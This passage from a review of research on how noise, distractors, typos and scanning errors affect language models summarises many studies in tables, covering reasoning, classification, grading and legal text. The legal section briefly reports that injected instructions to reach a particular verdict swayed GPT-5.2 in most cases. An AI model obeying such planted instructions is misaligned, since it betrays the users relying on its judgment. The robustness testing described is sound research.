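Spaces did by far the most harm, so they are a poor choice for measuring the effect of length alone. Neutral text did little harm here and almost none in the search for the code. But only one small model searched 32,000 tokens, and Liu did not test visible neutral text on exam questions beyond 4,100 tokens, so neutral text may still harm reasoning at greater lengths.

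### Random documents, old chats and close distractors

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested more realistic additions on seven reasoning models. They used 2,766 questions from 11 test sets covering document search, reasoning, software tool use, and social bias and other alignment problems. The models received each question alone, with random documents, with random chat histories, or with a hard negative, which is a distractor that resembles the question but doesn't help answer it. Some test sets came with hard negatives. For others, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them and checked that they neither changed the answer nor gave it away. In most test sets, the distractors averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

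The table gives the plain average of each model's 11 scores, calculated from the paper's results.

| Model | Question alone | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 67.3 | 60.8 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 63.5 | 54.4 | 53.8 | 40.5 |
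| Qwen3-4B | 62.7 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 40.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 |

The models kept 75 to 92% of their average score with random documents and 55 to 79% with hard negatives. The paper reports losses of up to 80.6% because it uses the harmonic mean, which one very low score can pull down sharply even when ten others are good. The 80.6% loss was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose score as a shop's customer-service agent fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Its plain average fell by 45%.

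Similarity mattered much more in some tasks than in others. On MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3 without distractors, 85.0 with random documents and 37.4 with hard negatives. On competition mathematics, it scored 87.7, 81.3 and 83.2 in the same three conditions, so similar text did no more harm than random text. Random chats were especially harmful in the customer-service task, reducing Gemini's score from 74.8 to 40.0. Old chats contain many requests, and a model that is supposed to act on requests may fail to distinguish those that still apply from those that don't.

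The paper's discussion also attributes Gemini's drop from 94.0% to 60.5% on a test of social bias to random text. But the results table lists 60.5% under hard negatives and 90.0% under random documents.

Lee and colleagues then sorted the question-distractor pairs into five groups by embedding similarity. As similarity increased, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the models probably used the extra reasoning to work out whether the similar text was relevant. However, the groups mix all three kinds of distractor, and the most similar group presumably consists largely of hard negatives. Some of the trend may therefore come from other differences between hard negatives and random text.

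### Near-copies of the evidence

Similar text may do more harm because of how a model distributes its attention. Each token receives a score for its relevance at a given step, and the share of attention that goes to the evidence is

*a* = exp(*s*) ÷ (exp(*s*) + Σ exp(*sⱼ*)),

where *s* is the score of the evidence and the *sⱼ* are the scores of everything else. Suppose the evidence scores 12 points more than every filler token. Since exp(12) is about 163,000, adding 32,000 filler tokens leaves the evidence with 163,000 ÷ 195,000, or 84% of the attention. A single near-copy that scored as high as the evidence would reduce its share to 50%. In Liu's five small models, this share explained 35 to 58% of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, while the length of the text explained 2 to 8%. The figures show a correlation, because Liu did not change the attention directly.

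Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) build a theory on the same formula in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. If the distractors' scores follow a bell curve, the highest of *N* scores lies roughly √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above the average, which is 3.0 for 100 distractors and 4.3 for 10,000. The evidence has to score higher than the top distractor. Measured attention in two models did not quite follow a bell curve, but the predicted maximum was usually close.

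In a test of the effect of similarity, Gemma-3-4B had to find a secret code hidden among 20, 50 or 100 other sentences. It always found the code when the other sentences were about unrelated subjects or gave numbers with a different label, such as "backup code". When the other sentences copied the one containing the code and changed only the number, accuracy fell to 0% with 20 sentences, 7% with 50 and 0% with 100.

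However, the near-copies made it impossible to tell which answer was correct, as when one sentence gives the secret code as 4821 and another as 7305. A model that picked at random among the original and *k* near-copies would be right once in *k* + 1 attempts. The table compares this rate with the results of a second test, in which Ghaffari and colleagues varied the number of near-copies among 50 distractors.

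| Near-copies | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B correct, % | 100 | 67 | 33 | 40 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Correct by guessing, % | 100 | 50 | 33 | 25 | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

With only 15 trials per column, the model's results are about what guessing would produce. The fall to zero is therefore weak evidence of how well the model reads. Such contradictions change the task, so they are not input noise.

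Liu's most striking result has the same problem. Accuracy fell to between 11 and 21% when texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens were filled with sentences similar to the evidence, but every one of those texts contained at least one sentence that gave a different code for the same item. Only some of the shorter texts contained such a contradiction. Accuracy was 25 to 52% in those texts and 97 to 100% in the other shorter texts.

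Ghaffari and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which each question had one correct answer among 300 records about fictional characters.

| The other 299 records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated objects | 100% | 100% |
| Same fictional world, other facts | 100% | 100% |
| Same sentence template, other characters | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| Same template, characters with the same surname | 100% | 98.3% |

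Records with the same template did the most harm, but Claude's loss came from four wrong answers out of 36, and about a third of its calls failed. Records with matching surnames used the same template but caused Claude no errors, so the template alone doesn't explain the loss. The experiment mainly shows that both models handled answerable distractors well.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) gives clearer evidence that distractors resembling the answer can lower performance. It placed a sentence about writing advice from a college classmate in a long text, then added sentences about advice from a professor or a high school classmate. One such distractor lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the text. Some distractors lowered performance more than others. Claude models often replied that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave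 a confident wrong answer.

*Haystack Engineering* (Li, Fu et al., 2025) tested ten models with Wikipedia documents retrieved by search programs. Documents similar in meaning to the question hurt performance more than documents that only shared words with it. In particular fields, similarity can take other forms, such as irrelevant numbers in word problems, or misleading comments and dead code in programs.

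### Coherent text and shuffled text

Chroma also ran the most direct test of coherence. It hid a sentence in a collection of essays or scientific papers, then compared the original text with the same text with all its sentences shuffled, which kept the length and subject the same. All 18 models, including versions of Claude 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, did better with the shuffled text.

This result is surprising, because one would expect an out-of-place sentence to be more noticeable in an orderly essay. Chroma does not explain it, but suggests that the structure of a text may influence attention. Perhaps the sentences of an essay refer to one another so much that they draw attention away from the hidden sentence, though nobody seems to have tested this.

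Chroma sells retrieval software, which selects relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything. The company therefore benefits from evidence that models handle long inputs badly, so an independent test would be valuable. Chroma has released its code, but no direct replication seems to have appeared. The shuffling result is less obviously useful to its business than the results on length.

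The nearest comparison is in *Haystack Engineering*, which tested models with documents in order of relevance and in random order. The Gemma-3 models and the long-context Qwen2.5 models did better with the relevance order, and the benefit grew with context length. Other models gained less consistently, and some did worse. The test moved whole documents, so each one stayed coherent, and ordering them by relevance also changed where the useful ones appeared.

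Shuffling can easily hurt performance when the model needs the shuffled text. *eTracer* (2026) shuffled the text in which a model had to find contradictions, and the model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell by 21.1%. Chroma's result therefore doesn't justify shuffling a service's documents, because the relevant passage may depend on the sentences around it.

### Number sequences, random tokens and words

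In the experiments so far, the filler was mostly part of the text the model had to search. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) put it at the beginning of the model's reply, and the model then had to answer immediately. They compared 17 kinds of filler on 1,000 multiplications of four-digit numbers, with about 100 tokens of filler each time. The prompt contained ten solved examples with the same filler.

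Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of the problems without filler. The table shows how ten of the fillers changed its score.

| Filler | Beginning of the sequence | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Fibonacci numbers | 1 1 2 3 5 8 | +1.5 |
| Ellipses | ... ... ... | +1.4 |
| Digits of pi | 3 1 4 1 5 9 | +1.2 |
| Counting in digits | 1 2 3 4 5 6 | −1.4 |
| Square numbers | 1 4 9 16 25 | −9.8 |
| Random numbers | 47 83 12 91 | −16.0 |
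| One repeated word | pause pause pause | −78.9 |
| Random tokens | xQ7 bR2 mK9 | −89.1 |
| Counting in words | one two three | −89.8 |
| Animal names | cat dog bear | −90.6 |

All the fillers made of words lowered the score far more than those made of numbers, dots or single letters. Predictability does not explain this difference. A repeated word has an entropy of 0 bits, yet it lowered the score by 78.9 points, while random numbers lowered it by 16.0. Counting in digits lowered it by 1.4 points and counting in words by 89.8, although both follow the same sequence.

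Where the losses were large, the form of the replies also changed. After a list of animals, for example, the model wrote at length instead of giving a short numerical answer. Much of the loss may therefore come from replies in the wrong form, which would explain why adding words hurt performance so much more than adding numbers in a task with numerical answers.

The ranking does not carry over to other models, so testing one filler on one model can mislead. The word "pause" raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 71.8% to 80.7% when it came after the question, but only to 73.4% when it came before, a gain that may be due to chance. With ten solved examples and 100 tokens of filler, Qwen3-235B gained an average of 0.8 points across 17 fillers, 12 of which helped. Without solved examples, several fillers that had helped this model, including random numbers and the digits of pi, lowered its score.

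### A different meaning of "structured"

These results seem to contradict the finding that predictable noise is easier to ignore. Spaces and a repeated word are completely predictable, but both severely reduced some models' performance. Sentences in their original order are easier to predict than shuffled ones, yet the models Chroma tested did worse with the original order.

Most of the conflict comes from two meanings of "structured". In the previous section, an invisible symbol after every letter formed a pattern that could help a model separate noise from text, because the text itself did not have that pattern. In this section, structured noise usually means text that makes sense or resembles the evidence. Ghaffari and colleagues' 300 records all have the same form, including the one with the answer, so their regularity doesn't help the model find it. Each sentence in a coherent essay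 prepares for the next, but this predictability doesn't show that the essay is irrelevant. A pattern can help when it distinguishes the noise from the text the model needs, but it can do harm when both share it.

A model is unlikely to treat spaces and repeated words as evidence, so the harm they do needs another explanation. They may do harm because long runs of them are rare in ordinary text, or because they change the form of the reply. The earlier experiments showed only that predictable noise can do less harm than random noise, not that it is harmless. Liu's comparison of a repeated sentence with random words could not show a similar advantage for the repeated sentence, because accuracy was close to 100% with both.

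For a test of length, ordinary prose on an unrelated subject is therefore a better filler than spaces or a repeated word. The filler should come before the question, as in most of Lee and colleagues' tests, because a model may otherwise respond to whatever text comes last. For a test of distractor similarity, a person should answer a sample of the questions using the input with its distractors, to check that each still has exactly one correct answer. Counting replies in the wrong format separately from wrong answers would show whether the filler made the model misread the evidence or only changed how it replied.

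## Effects on ordinary prose

Ordinary prose tolerates noise well because it usually contains several clues to the same meaning. A customer might write, "These boots leak, I've only worn them twice, and I want my money back." If a typo makes "money" unreadable, a program that sorts messages can still recognise a complaint and a request for a refund, because it needs only the gist. But a question about how often the customer wore the boots depends on "twice", which nothing else in the message can replace.

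*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on a task that tolerates some noise, sorting requests to a voice assistant by intent. Among the 28 reasonably accurate models, writing everything in lower case had no measurable effect, removing punctuation had almost none, and swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on average. Typos did the most harm, but the amount varied widely between models. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean text, 71.8%, but typos lowered its accuracy by nearly nine times as much as they lowered Qwen2.5-7B's.

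*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Character typos at a 20% rate lowered a small model's score by 12 to 16 points on entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, but changed its decision on at most 3% of emergency triage notes. One note mentions chest pressure spreading to the left arm, very low blood pressure and cold, clammy skin, so a reader who misses one sign still has the others. Delaunay planted the signs in the notes, and real notes may contain fewer.

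Mild noise also reduces accuracy only slightly across varied tasks. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on seven French tasks, including rating reviews, reading comprehension and judging moral choices. They removed apostrophes from about 5% of the words, removed accents from about 10%, or added typos to about 10%, and left numbers unchanged. Accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points.

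### The same typos on five tasks

Zhao and colleagues made the broadest comparison of tasks, using a typo generator that imitates human typing. The generator picks words with a probability proportional to the square root of their length, so a nine-letter word is one and a half times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter word. It never changes a word's first letter and is more likely to change later letters. Insertions make up about 15% of the typos, and deletions, replacements and swaps make up about 28% each. A replacement letter comes from the next key to the left or right, and swaps affect only neighbouring letters that a touch typist would type with different hands. After each typo, the generator halves that word's chance of getting another.

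To check the result, at least 15 people per language judged whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. Half the sentences came from this generator and half from a naive one that ignored the keyboard layout. In English, the average rater accepted 10.0 of the 15 keyboard-based sentences and 4.8 of the 15 naive ones. Raters found the keyboard-based typos significantly more natural in all 12 languages except Arabic. The Georgian judgments are less reliable because nine of the 15 raters had only a basic knowledge of the language.

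The experiment covered Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, English, French, Georgian, German, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Russian and Tamil, but only reading comprehension and translation were available in all 12 languages. It tested 18 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, made up of three sizes each from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with and without extra training in following instructions. The generator added 10, 40 or 70 typos per 100 words to both the question and the three solved examples before it.

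At 10% noise, the average entailment score of the instruction-trained Qwen models hardly changed, but their reading comprehension score fell from just over 50% to about 45%. Their school mathematics score fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at 70% noise, and the Gemma models' score fell from about 48% to 33% at 40% noise. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models can often infer the meaning of noisy text in simple classification, but that reasoning makes them more fragile.

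That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because a model can guess one in three entailment answers correctly but almost never the answer to a mathematics problem. The table gives Gemma-3-4B's scores, averaged over English, French, German and Hindi. The last column gives the score at 70% as a share of the score at 10%, after subtracting the score expected from guessing from both.

| Task | 10% typos | 40% | 70% | Kept above guessing |
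|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 44% |
| Reading comprehension | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 71% |
| Exam questions | 43.4 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 34% |
| School mathematics | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 | 72% |
| Translation | 35.4 | 31.4 | 29.7 | 84% |

By this measure, heavy typos did more damage to entailment than to mathematics. The calculation covers one model and starts from lightly damaged text, so it doesn't contradict the finding that 10% typos barely affected entailment. But it suggests that entailment is a poor example of a robust task. Delaunay's result and the losses of 5.3 to 10.6 points on English entailment in the WikiTypo experiment also suggest this. Entailment often depends on a single word, as in "The shop opens on Sundays" and "The shop never opens on Sundays".

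On the mathematics problems, the models had to reason step by step in at most 200 tokens. If noise made them write more, this limit could have cut off some correct solutions.

### Natural and naive typos

Gemma-3-4B's scores differed little between generators on entailment but a great deal on mathematics. The scores are again for four languages, with recorded misspellings from WikiTypo for comparison.

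| Task and typo rate | Naive | WikiTypo | Keyboard-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, 10% | 56.3 | 57.7 | 55.8 |
| Entailment, 70% | 40.7 | 38.8 | 43.2 |
| Mathematics, 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| Mathematics, 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| Mathematics, 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

The keyboard-based typos were the mildest of the three types in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and rate, although the paper describes their effect as generally lying between those of the other two. In a second test, with Qwen3-4B, naive typos also did significantly more harm in mathematics and reading comprehension but not in entailment.

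Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle natural typos better because their training data contained similar ones. Another possible reason is that the keyboard-based generator leaves numbers and first letters intact, which may preserve the most useful parts of the text. Zhao and colleagues do not specify whether the naive generator alters numbers, only that it uses the same four operations without the keyboard constraints. If it does alter them, this could explain much of the 27-point gap in mathematics at the highest rate, and the gap would be weak evidence about natural typing.

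### Languages and model size

Typos at the 10% level usually did the most harm in languages with less training data or a non-Latin script. The Qwen models lost 17.5% of their average score in Bengali and 10.0% in Hindi, but only 3.3% in French. The Gemma models lost 11.9% in Russian and improved by 2.0% in English. The paper calls English consistently the most robust language, but the Qwen models lost 5.6% in English, more than in French, German, Russian or Arabic. The averages also cover different tasks in different languages, and Greek may look robust partly because its average includes no mathematics.

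Typos in the source text hurt translation into English more than translation from English. This is further evidence that models handle noisy text better in English than in most other languages.

Larger models usually lost a smaller share of their score. At 10% noise, the loss fell from 9.9% for the smallest Gemma models to 3.7% for the largest, but the middle-sized Qwen models lost more than the small ones. Extra training in following instructions and more solved examples in the prompt each raised scores without making the models more robust.

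The generator can't handle writing systems in which people type something other than the final characters. Korean keyboards, for example, combine several letters into one syllable block, so one wrong letter changes the whole block. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that such errors lowered exam scores more than missing spaces did, even for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B. Repeating a four-model test with two other random seeds changed the average by at most 0.07 points, so the choice of which syllables to damage hardly affected the result.

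### One irrelevant word

Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, added one unrelated word, such as "banana" or "quantum", to the end of each question. They used 900 questions, divided equally among easy science, school mathematics and exam subjects, and limited each reply to one token. Accuracy fell in all seven models, though the fall for Llama-3.2-1B could have been due to chance. GPT-5-nano's accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points (a relative drop of 6.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 13.2 points (22.3%).

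The effect shrank in most models when they could reply freely.

| Model | One token, clean → extra word | Relative change | Free reply, clean → extra word | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7 → 60.3 | −6.9% | 76.2 → 74.6 | −2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 → 45.9 | −22.3% | 79.4 → 77.7 | −2.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.4 → 15.7 | −35.7% | 13.3 → 11.1 | −17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.0 → 19.5 | −25.0% | 30.8 → 30.4 | −1.1% |
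| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.9 → 30.4 | −10.2% | 38.2 → 34.3 | −10.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.1 → 10.0 | −10.0% | 18.0 → 17.8 | −0.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 28.7 → 25.1 | −12.6% | 39.1 → 38.3 | −2.0% |

When models could reply freely, only Gemini and Qwen2.5-7B had statistically significant losses. A stray word at the end of the input seems to matter most when the model has to answer immediately after it. Nearly three quarters of Gemini's one-token loss came from mathematics, where its accuracy fell from 82.0% to 53.0%. GPT-5-nano had no loss in mathematics but fell from 62.7% to 51.8% on exam subjects. The 22.3% average is therefore a poor guide to how Gemini handles an odd word in an ordinary message.

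The tone of the added word mattered less consistently. Polite words such as "please" did not significantly help any model, and random words did more harm than mildly rude ones in six of the seven models. To look for a cause, Shimgekar and colleagues traced the internal features of three small models and found that an extra word strengthened the features they called perturbation-sensitive. But they had selected those features because their strength varied with the added word, so the finding partly follows from the selection.

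### Clinical text and missing words

Noise sometimes appears to do no harm. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older medical text classifier, on judging the sentiment of tweets and classifying medical abstracts by disease. The GPT and Llama models also answered questions about clinical notes. The noise consisted of typos, homophones (such as "decease" for "disease") and redaction, which removed words.

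Performance was stable or better in 151 of 270 cases, and better in 38 of them. "Stable" includes losses of up to 5%. The 270 cases reduce to 72 comparisons if each result is counted under only one measure, because the larger figure counts each classification result four times, once for each measure, and each question-answering result three times.

| Noise | Improved | Stable | Fell by 5 to 50% | Fell by more than half |
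|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Redaction | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Redaction did the most harm, as expected, because it removes information. One question asked how a drug had affected a patient's "scleral icterus" (yellowing of the eyes) and quality of life. Redaction deleted "icterus" and "life", leaving a question that even a doctor could only partly reconstruct. The program removed only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which carry most of the meaning, so deleting words at random would probably do less damage. The amounts of noise also differed, with redaction removing up to 50% of the words and homophones replacing at most 30%.

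Some improvements may be artefacts of grading. One model classified an abstract about gallbladder cancer under tumours, but the answer key listed it under digestive diseases. When the noise affected key terms such as "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model gave the expected answer. Joshi interprets this as noise weakening a distracting clue. However, the original answer was medically reasonable, so the higher score doesn't mean the model understood the abstract better.

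### Noisy text and model graders

Language models also grade prose that may contain typos. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a scoring system that uses GPT-5 models to assess students' short answers about workplace and study situations. The score is meant to reflect skills such as teamwork and to ignore spelling. They randomly altered characters in 545 answers and rescored them on a scale from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.11 on clean text, 3.21 with 10% of characters altered and 2.98 with 30%, although a 30% rate damages about five in six five-letter words. It fell to 2.24 at 40% and 1.70 at 50%.

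This is impressive, but individual scores may still have changed in both directions. Both researchers also work for the company that built the system.

Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, found a more worrying pattern in individual verdicts. They used 3,822 short, model-written texts about situations that might invite a stereotype. In one, two employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. Four models judged whether each text favoured one person, favoured the other or was neutral. The researchers then added noise and counted how many verdicts changed. The table shows the results with typos in about 30% of the words.

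| Grader | Verdicts changed | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |

Llama changed about 11% of its neutral verdicts to biased ones and about 0.1% of its biased verdicts to neutral ones, so its imbalance is not due to a larger supply of neutral verdicts. For GPT-5.4, the difference between the two directions is within chance. When the researchers combined typos with informal spelling and missing punctuation, Llama changed 288 verdicts from neutral to biased and none from biased to neutral. GPT-5.4 changed 28 to biased and 38 to neutral, a difference that is again within chance. With three other random versions of the combined noise, Llama changed between 253 and 288 verdicts to biased and three or four to neutral.

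Ryu and colleagues suggest that a grader must take in the whole text to reach a neutral verdict, while a surviving fragment is enough to suggest that the text favours someone. Llama's results also fit a simpler explanation, that noise made it fall back on a preferred answer. It already chose option B twice as often as A on clean text, and 258 of its 288 new biased verdicts favoured the person listed as B.

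"Biased" means only that the grader thought the text favoured one of the two people, whether or not the choice matched a stereotype. No one checked whether the grader's verdicts on the clean texts were correct. The experiment still shows that a weak grader can report more bias in a badly typed collection than in a clean copy of the same texts. A comparison of two online forums could therefore make one look more biased just because its users type more carelessly.

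### Choosing tasks and measures

A test on prose should include one task that needs only the gist and one that depends on a detail, preferably using the same texts. With customer emails, a model could sort the messages by topic and extract the delivery date or say whether the customer has already received a refund. A model that sorts noisy emails accurately may still get a date wrong or miss the word "not". Testers should decide in advance whether the noise may alter such details, and report results separately for tests that allow this and tests that don't.

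For tasks with fixed answers, accuracy above guessing is a good main measure, along with the share of answers that change. Counting the changes in each direction would have revealed Llama's problem even if its overall accuracy had stayed the same. If a model's replies vary from run to run, the tester should also run the clean text twice, because some answers will change even without noise.

Noise can worsen a model's probabilities before it changes the answers. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, which are 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. If the probability of the right answer in a two-way choice falls from 90% to 60%, accuracy stays the same, but the Brier score rises from 0.02 to 0.32. In the French experiment, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points at the higher noise level, while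 its Brier score worsened significantly, from 0.276 to 0.289. Yu and colleagues also found that larger models lost less accuracy but did not consistently keep better probabilities. The quality of the probabilities matters when a service uses them to pass uncertain cases to a person.

Open-ended answers are harder to score. Joshi used measures such as ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and BERTScore, which compares the words of the two answers by meaning. Both can miss a decisive error. "The scan shows a fracture" and "The scan shows no fracture" share four of their five words but contradict each other.

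A better method is to list, before the test, the facts that a correct answer must contain, and check each reply for those facts and for contradictions. For a summary of a complaint, the list might include the product, the fault, the date and what the customer wants. A person can check every reply in a small test. In a larger one, a strong model can do most of the checking if a person reviews a sample. The grader should see the clean source text but not know which replies came from noisy input.

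A program can check some requirements. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) scored open-ended replies this way, using instructions such as a request for exactly two answers separated by six asterisks. This makes grading consistent but measures only whether the model followed the instruction, so a summary of the right length can pass even if it gives the wrong date.

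## Effects on legal text

Much of a contract consists of stock phrases such as "including but not limited to", which a model can restore from a few surviving letters. But the outcome of a dispute may depend on a number, a cross-reference or the word "not", which a model can rarely infer from the rest of the sentence. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) describes legal documents as full of long sentences, nested clauses and precise wording, where a subtle change can dramatically alter the meaning.

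Legal documents are also long, so even a very low error rate can damage something important. In a contract of 60,000 characters, for example, 300 might belong to decisive items. If a scan gets 0.1% of characters wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all 300 are correct is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, so about one such contract in four has an error in a decisive item. At an error rate of 1%, about 95% of such contracts have at least one.

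### Small changes with legal effect

Suppose a lease contains these two sentences: "The tenant may end this lease by giving 30 days' written notice under Section 4(b). The deposit is not refundable."

| Damaged text | Change | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days' writen notice | one letter lost | none |
| 80 days' written notice | one digit replaced | the tenant must give 50 more days' notice |
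| under Section 4(d) | one letter replaced | a different rule applies |
| The deposit is refundable | one word lost | the tenant gets the deposit back |

Only the first change leaves a visible error. The others can't be detected unless another part of the lease contradicts them. A model that answers "80 days" has read the altered text correctly, but its answer is wrong for the original lease.

If a scan leaves a gap, as in "_0 days", a model may fill in 30 because 30-day notice periods are common. This guess will often be right, but it will be wrong for contracts with unusual terms, which are most worth checking.

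Average accuracy can hide such errors. Suppose a test has 100 questions about leases, and five of them depend on a number, a cross-reference or a "not". A model that gets three of those five wrong and everything else right scores 97% overall, but only 40% on those five.

Models can also miss a decisive change in clean text. In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) altered the facts of short Chinese criminal cases so that different statutes applied, for example by raising the amount of money involved or making an intentional act negligent. GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 out of 1 for changing its choice of statutes when it should, and 0.69 for choosing the right ones. The first score is lenient because the paper's formula counts any change of answer, even to another wrong one.

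Chen and colleagues also added misleading material that should have made no difference, such as irrelevant statutes or instructions to reach a particular verdict. GPT-5.2 then kept its original answer in only 6% of cases. These additions were deliberate attacks, so the result is weak evidence about typos or bad scans. The 0.74 result is more relevant here, because it shows that a model may give the wrong answer about an altered clause even when every word is legible.

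### Typos and substituted words in law exams

Ioannou and colleagues added noise to LEXam, a collection of law school exam questions in English and German. They used 500 four-choice questions and 400 open questions in each language, and another model graded the open answers from 1 to 5. On clean text, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 48% of the multiple-choice questions correctly in English and 40% in German. Its open answers averaged 3.71 in English and 2.77 in German. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash did better. They tested randomly inserted characters only on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

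| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Clean | Characters inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, English | 74% | 74% |
| Multiple choice, German | 51% | 47% |
| Open questions, English | 4.14 | 4.02 |
| Open questions, German | 3.62 | 3.19 |

The drop on German multiple-choice questions could be due to chance, but the drop on German open questions is probably too large for that. Performance in English held up well, though it is unclear how much noise the model was given, because the paper puts the rate at 30% of tokens in one place and 30% of characters in another. Changing 30% of characters would damage far more words. Insertion was also the least harmful single operation in Zhuo and colleagues' experiments.

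The second test used a rough kind of paraphrase, in which a program replaced 15% of the tokens with words that BERT, an older language model, predicted from the context. Both Gemini models did worse, especially on the open questions. Ioannou and colleagues conclude that changing words does more harm than changing characters.

However, a replacement word that suits the context may still change the meaning. Replacing "tenant" with "landlord" in "The tenant must repair the roof" produces an equally natural sentence but shifts the obligation to the other party. Such replacements may therefore have changed the correct answer to some of the exam questions or left them without one.

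The paper's test on ordinary sentence pairs raises the same doubt. After the substitutions, Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly replied that the sentences neither implied nor contradicted each other. Ioannou and colleagues interpret this as the model defaulting to a safe answer. But replacing words in two related sentences often makes them unrelated, so many of these replies may have been correct.

The study also covered terms of service, European Union legislation and court judgments, but only with clean text. Exam questions are much shorter than most contracts, so these results are weak evidence about long legal documents.

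### Scanned documents

People often print a contract to sign it and then scan the signed copy. *Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for including simulated scanning errors in a test called FailSafe Long Context QA. However, the test documents are annual reports that US companies filed with the financial regulator, not contracts.

The test has 220 examples, most longer than 16,000 tokens. A program deleted, replaced and inserted characters with a probability of at most 10%, which raised the number of tokens by about 30%. In separate conditions, the document stayed clean but the question was misspelt, incomplete or free of technical terms. Another model compared each answer with a reference answer and rated it from 1 to 6, and a rating of 4 or more counted as acceptable. The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers for six of the 24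 models. The last column counts only examples where the model gave an acceptable answer in all five conditions.

| Model | Clean | Scanning errors | Misspelt question | Lay wording | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 98 | 90 | 96 | 95 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 94 | 92 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94 | 91 | 94 | 92 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 88 | 94 | 91 | 80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91 | 80 | 90 | 82 | 70 |
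| Phi-3-mini | 86 | 69 | 85 | 79 | 58 |

Scanning errors lowered the 24 models' scores by about 7 points on average, and every model kept at least 80% of its score on clean text. GPT-4o scored between 92 and 95% in each condition but gave acceptable answers in all five for only 85% of the examples, so it failed on different questions in different conditions. The models are now old, and the scores do not separate questions about a single figure from questions about the gist.

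*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a more direct test, which used the output of real text-recognition software. Its collection covers seven fields and includes 95 legal documents, 65 of them from CUAD, a set of contracts for research on contract review. A search program selected passages, and two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, used them to answer questions. The scores below are averages on a 0 to 100 scale, first with human-corrected text and then with the output of the best and worst of six recognition systems for each field.

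| Field | Corrected text | Best system | Worst system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 49.6 | 48.1 | 41.1 |
| Finance | 27.2 | 22.9 | 13.1 |
| All seven | 36.1 | 31.1 | 22.2 |

The models kept 83 to 97% of their score on legal documents, more than in any other field. This may be because the contracts consist of dense text, while recognition software struggled most with charts and other material that is not plain text.

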